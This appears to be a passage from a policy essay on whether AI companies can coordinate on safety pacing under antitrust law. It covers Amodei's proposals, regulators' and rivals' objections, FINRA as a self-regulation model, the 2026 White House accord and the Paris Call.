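Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that Lehane didn't expect to need an antitrust waiver. He pointed out that airlines share sensitive safety information, and that the Obama administration had said companies could exchange information about cyberattacks.

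Lehane's examples support sharing information, but airlines don't make agreements with each other about how quickly to introduce new planes. OpenAI may have thought it needed no waiver because it had more limited cooperation in mind than Amodei did. If the talks had turned to a joint limit on training, OpenAI would have faced the same legal problem as Anthropic.

Congress had already started on the narrower problem. A Senate bill from July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, sponsored by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, would protect AI companies from some antitrust claims when they cooperate on safety. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill of this kind, arguing that it would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought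 to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

### The objections

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Attorney General Todd Blanche, whose department shares federal antitrust enforcement with the FTC, declined to prejudge the matter. The administration's attitude seems to have hardened later, judging by Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

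Ferguson has good reason to worry about combining an agreement to slow down with regulations that keep newcomers out. If established companies agree to slow down but anyone can enter the market, a newcomer can overtake them and the agreement will probably collapse. If regulations keep newcomers out but the established companies still compete, customers at least get better models. With both, the companies can slow down without anyone overtaking them. This is a strong argument against a broad exemption, but a weak one against an exemption that only lets companies warn each other about security flaws.

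Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading companies of using fear to get control of the rules. Yildirim reported that he called their proposal "a cartel by another name". Cohere has an obvious commercial interest in opposing the proposal, because it would have to follow standards that its larger competitors had written. Gomez could also be right, since a dominant firm would raise its rivals' costs by writing such standards.

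In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposed a way to structure safety talks.

Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities, but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and argued that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to balance lost competition against safety.

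Companies could ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a letter from the department doesn't stop a private company from suing. This matters little if the plan is to share test results, but it matters more if the plan is to exclude a competitor, because the excluded company is the one most likely to sue.

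### The second essay

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei put more weight on legislation and proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and measures to control the overall pace. Such a law would solve the antitrust problem, because companies that slow down to comply with a statute have not made an agreement with each other. It would also bind a company that refused to cooperate.

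Anthropic also took two steps by itself, which required no waiver. It will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using the model to improve its successors, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, noted that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which is weak evidence that investors didn't think it had given up much.

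Some critics wanted a bigger slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate rapid self-improvement from an extremely capable system. Over six generations, 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to roughly 12 to 18 months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thought that even a much longer American slowdown would not make the risk very small without an international agreement, because a long enough slowdown would probably outlast America's lead over China.

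Amodei also opposed using a federal law to weaken companies' liability. According to Mowshowitz, who agreed, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules. Lenox thought safety programmes attract risky firms partly because membership can help them in court. Keeping companies liable would remove that attraction.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. By early December, neither an antitrust exemption for AI companies nor any of the main safety bills was known to have become law. One of those bills, the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require the leading developers to accept independent audits. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another proposal that would reportedly let the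 commerce secretary send government auditors to test models. Thune, the majority leader, had warned in September that passing anything soon would be difficult. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, pointed out that Democrats will control both houses from January. A different majority may therefore write the final text.

### How the brokers' regulator excludes firms

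FINRA, the brokers' regulator, is funded by competing firms and can exclude one of them without breaking antitrust law. It has three features that AI industry groups lack.

Because the law makes membership compulsory for most brokers, a firm can't escape discipline by resigning unless it also leaves the business.

FINRA can also punish its members. It inspects firms, investigates complaints, and can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it.

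The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. A firm that loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court.

Government supervision answers much of the objection to the Fashion Originators' Guild, which wrote its own rules and judged violations itself, but a supervised body still faces limits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities firms and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, because its legal power to regulate itself did not excuse a boycott without notice or a hearing. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A similar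 AI body would have to give an accused developer a fair chance to defend itself, which would take time.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants a body like FINRA for AI, paid for by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Amodei prefers a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block model releases from the day it opened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the two proposals and noted that the body Hassabis wants would start out voluntary. That would be legally awkward because, until Congress acted, competitors would be judging one another without the statute that protects FINRA.

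Lawfare suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could provide some of the groundwork, but noted that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Even with these, the forum might miss the worst offenders. Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, and to its predecessor while he ran one of the largest frauds in history.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

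The two main agreements of autumn 2026 are much weaker than the FINRA model. Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, promising four layers of control: internal safeguards, internal audits, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reported that the accord left open the possibility of legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

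Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

| | FINRA | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | Most brokerage firms, as the law requires | Six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | France, Canada and four other countries, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
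| Who stayed out | Few firms can | Every other developer, including the Chinese ones | The United States, China, Google and Meta, among others |
| What happens to a firm that breaks its promise | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No set penalty | No set penalty |

The accord's best feature is that xAI joined it. No private industry group had gotten xAI, Google and OpenAI to make the same safety promises. They may have joined because the accord committed them to so little. Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules. The other signatories have no agreed way to punish a company that skips its audit, though that company might face political pressure, and the FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers.

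The White House setting wouldn't protect them if they invented one. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although the companies said federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. Official approval protects companies when a statute authorises it, which is why Amodei asked for more than encouragement.

The Paris Call lets each company decide when outside testing is appropriate, so competitors would struggle to prove that a company had broken its word. Google and Meta haven't joined, so their competitors can't hold them to it.

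### Musk, Zuckerberg and Karpf

Musk welcomed Amodei's September essay, but his support for a slowdown deserves some caution. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and he set up xAI that same month. He could have sincerely wanted everyone to stop without wanting to stop alone. Companies in a race are usually in this position, so a promise to slow down is worth much more when someone can enforce it.

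Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as several layers of auditing and controls and said the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. Audits can give the public that confidence even if they don't make a company more careful. They are more likely to do both if the auditors publish bad results, because the public then has a reason to believe the good ones.

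Karpf doubts that private monitoring will work without the government behind it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks let supervisors in because the law requires it and they fear large fines. He also questioned who would pay the evaluators. If their salaries came from Anthropic's funders, they would depend on people invested in Anthropic's success. If they earned much less than the engineers they worked beside, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

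The history of nuclear power partly supports Karpf. Inspectors paid by the industry influenced American nuclear plants, but they had the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator. Anthropic's evaluators have no such backing, and Karpf quoted another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. An evaluator dismissed by a company can tell the public why only if its contract allows it.
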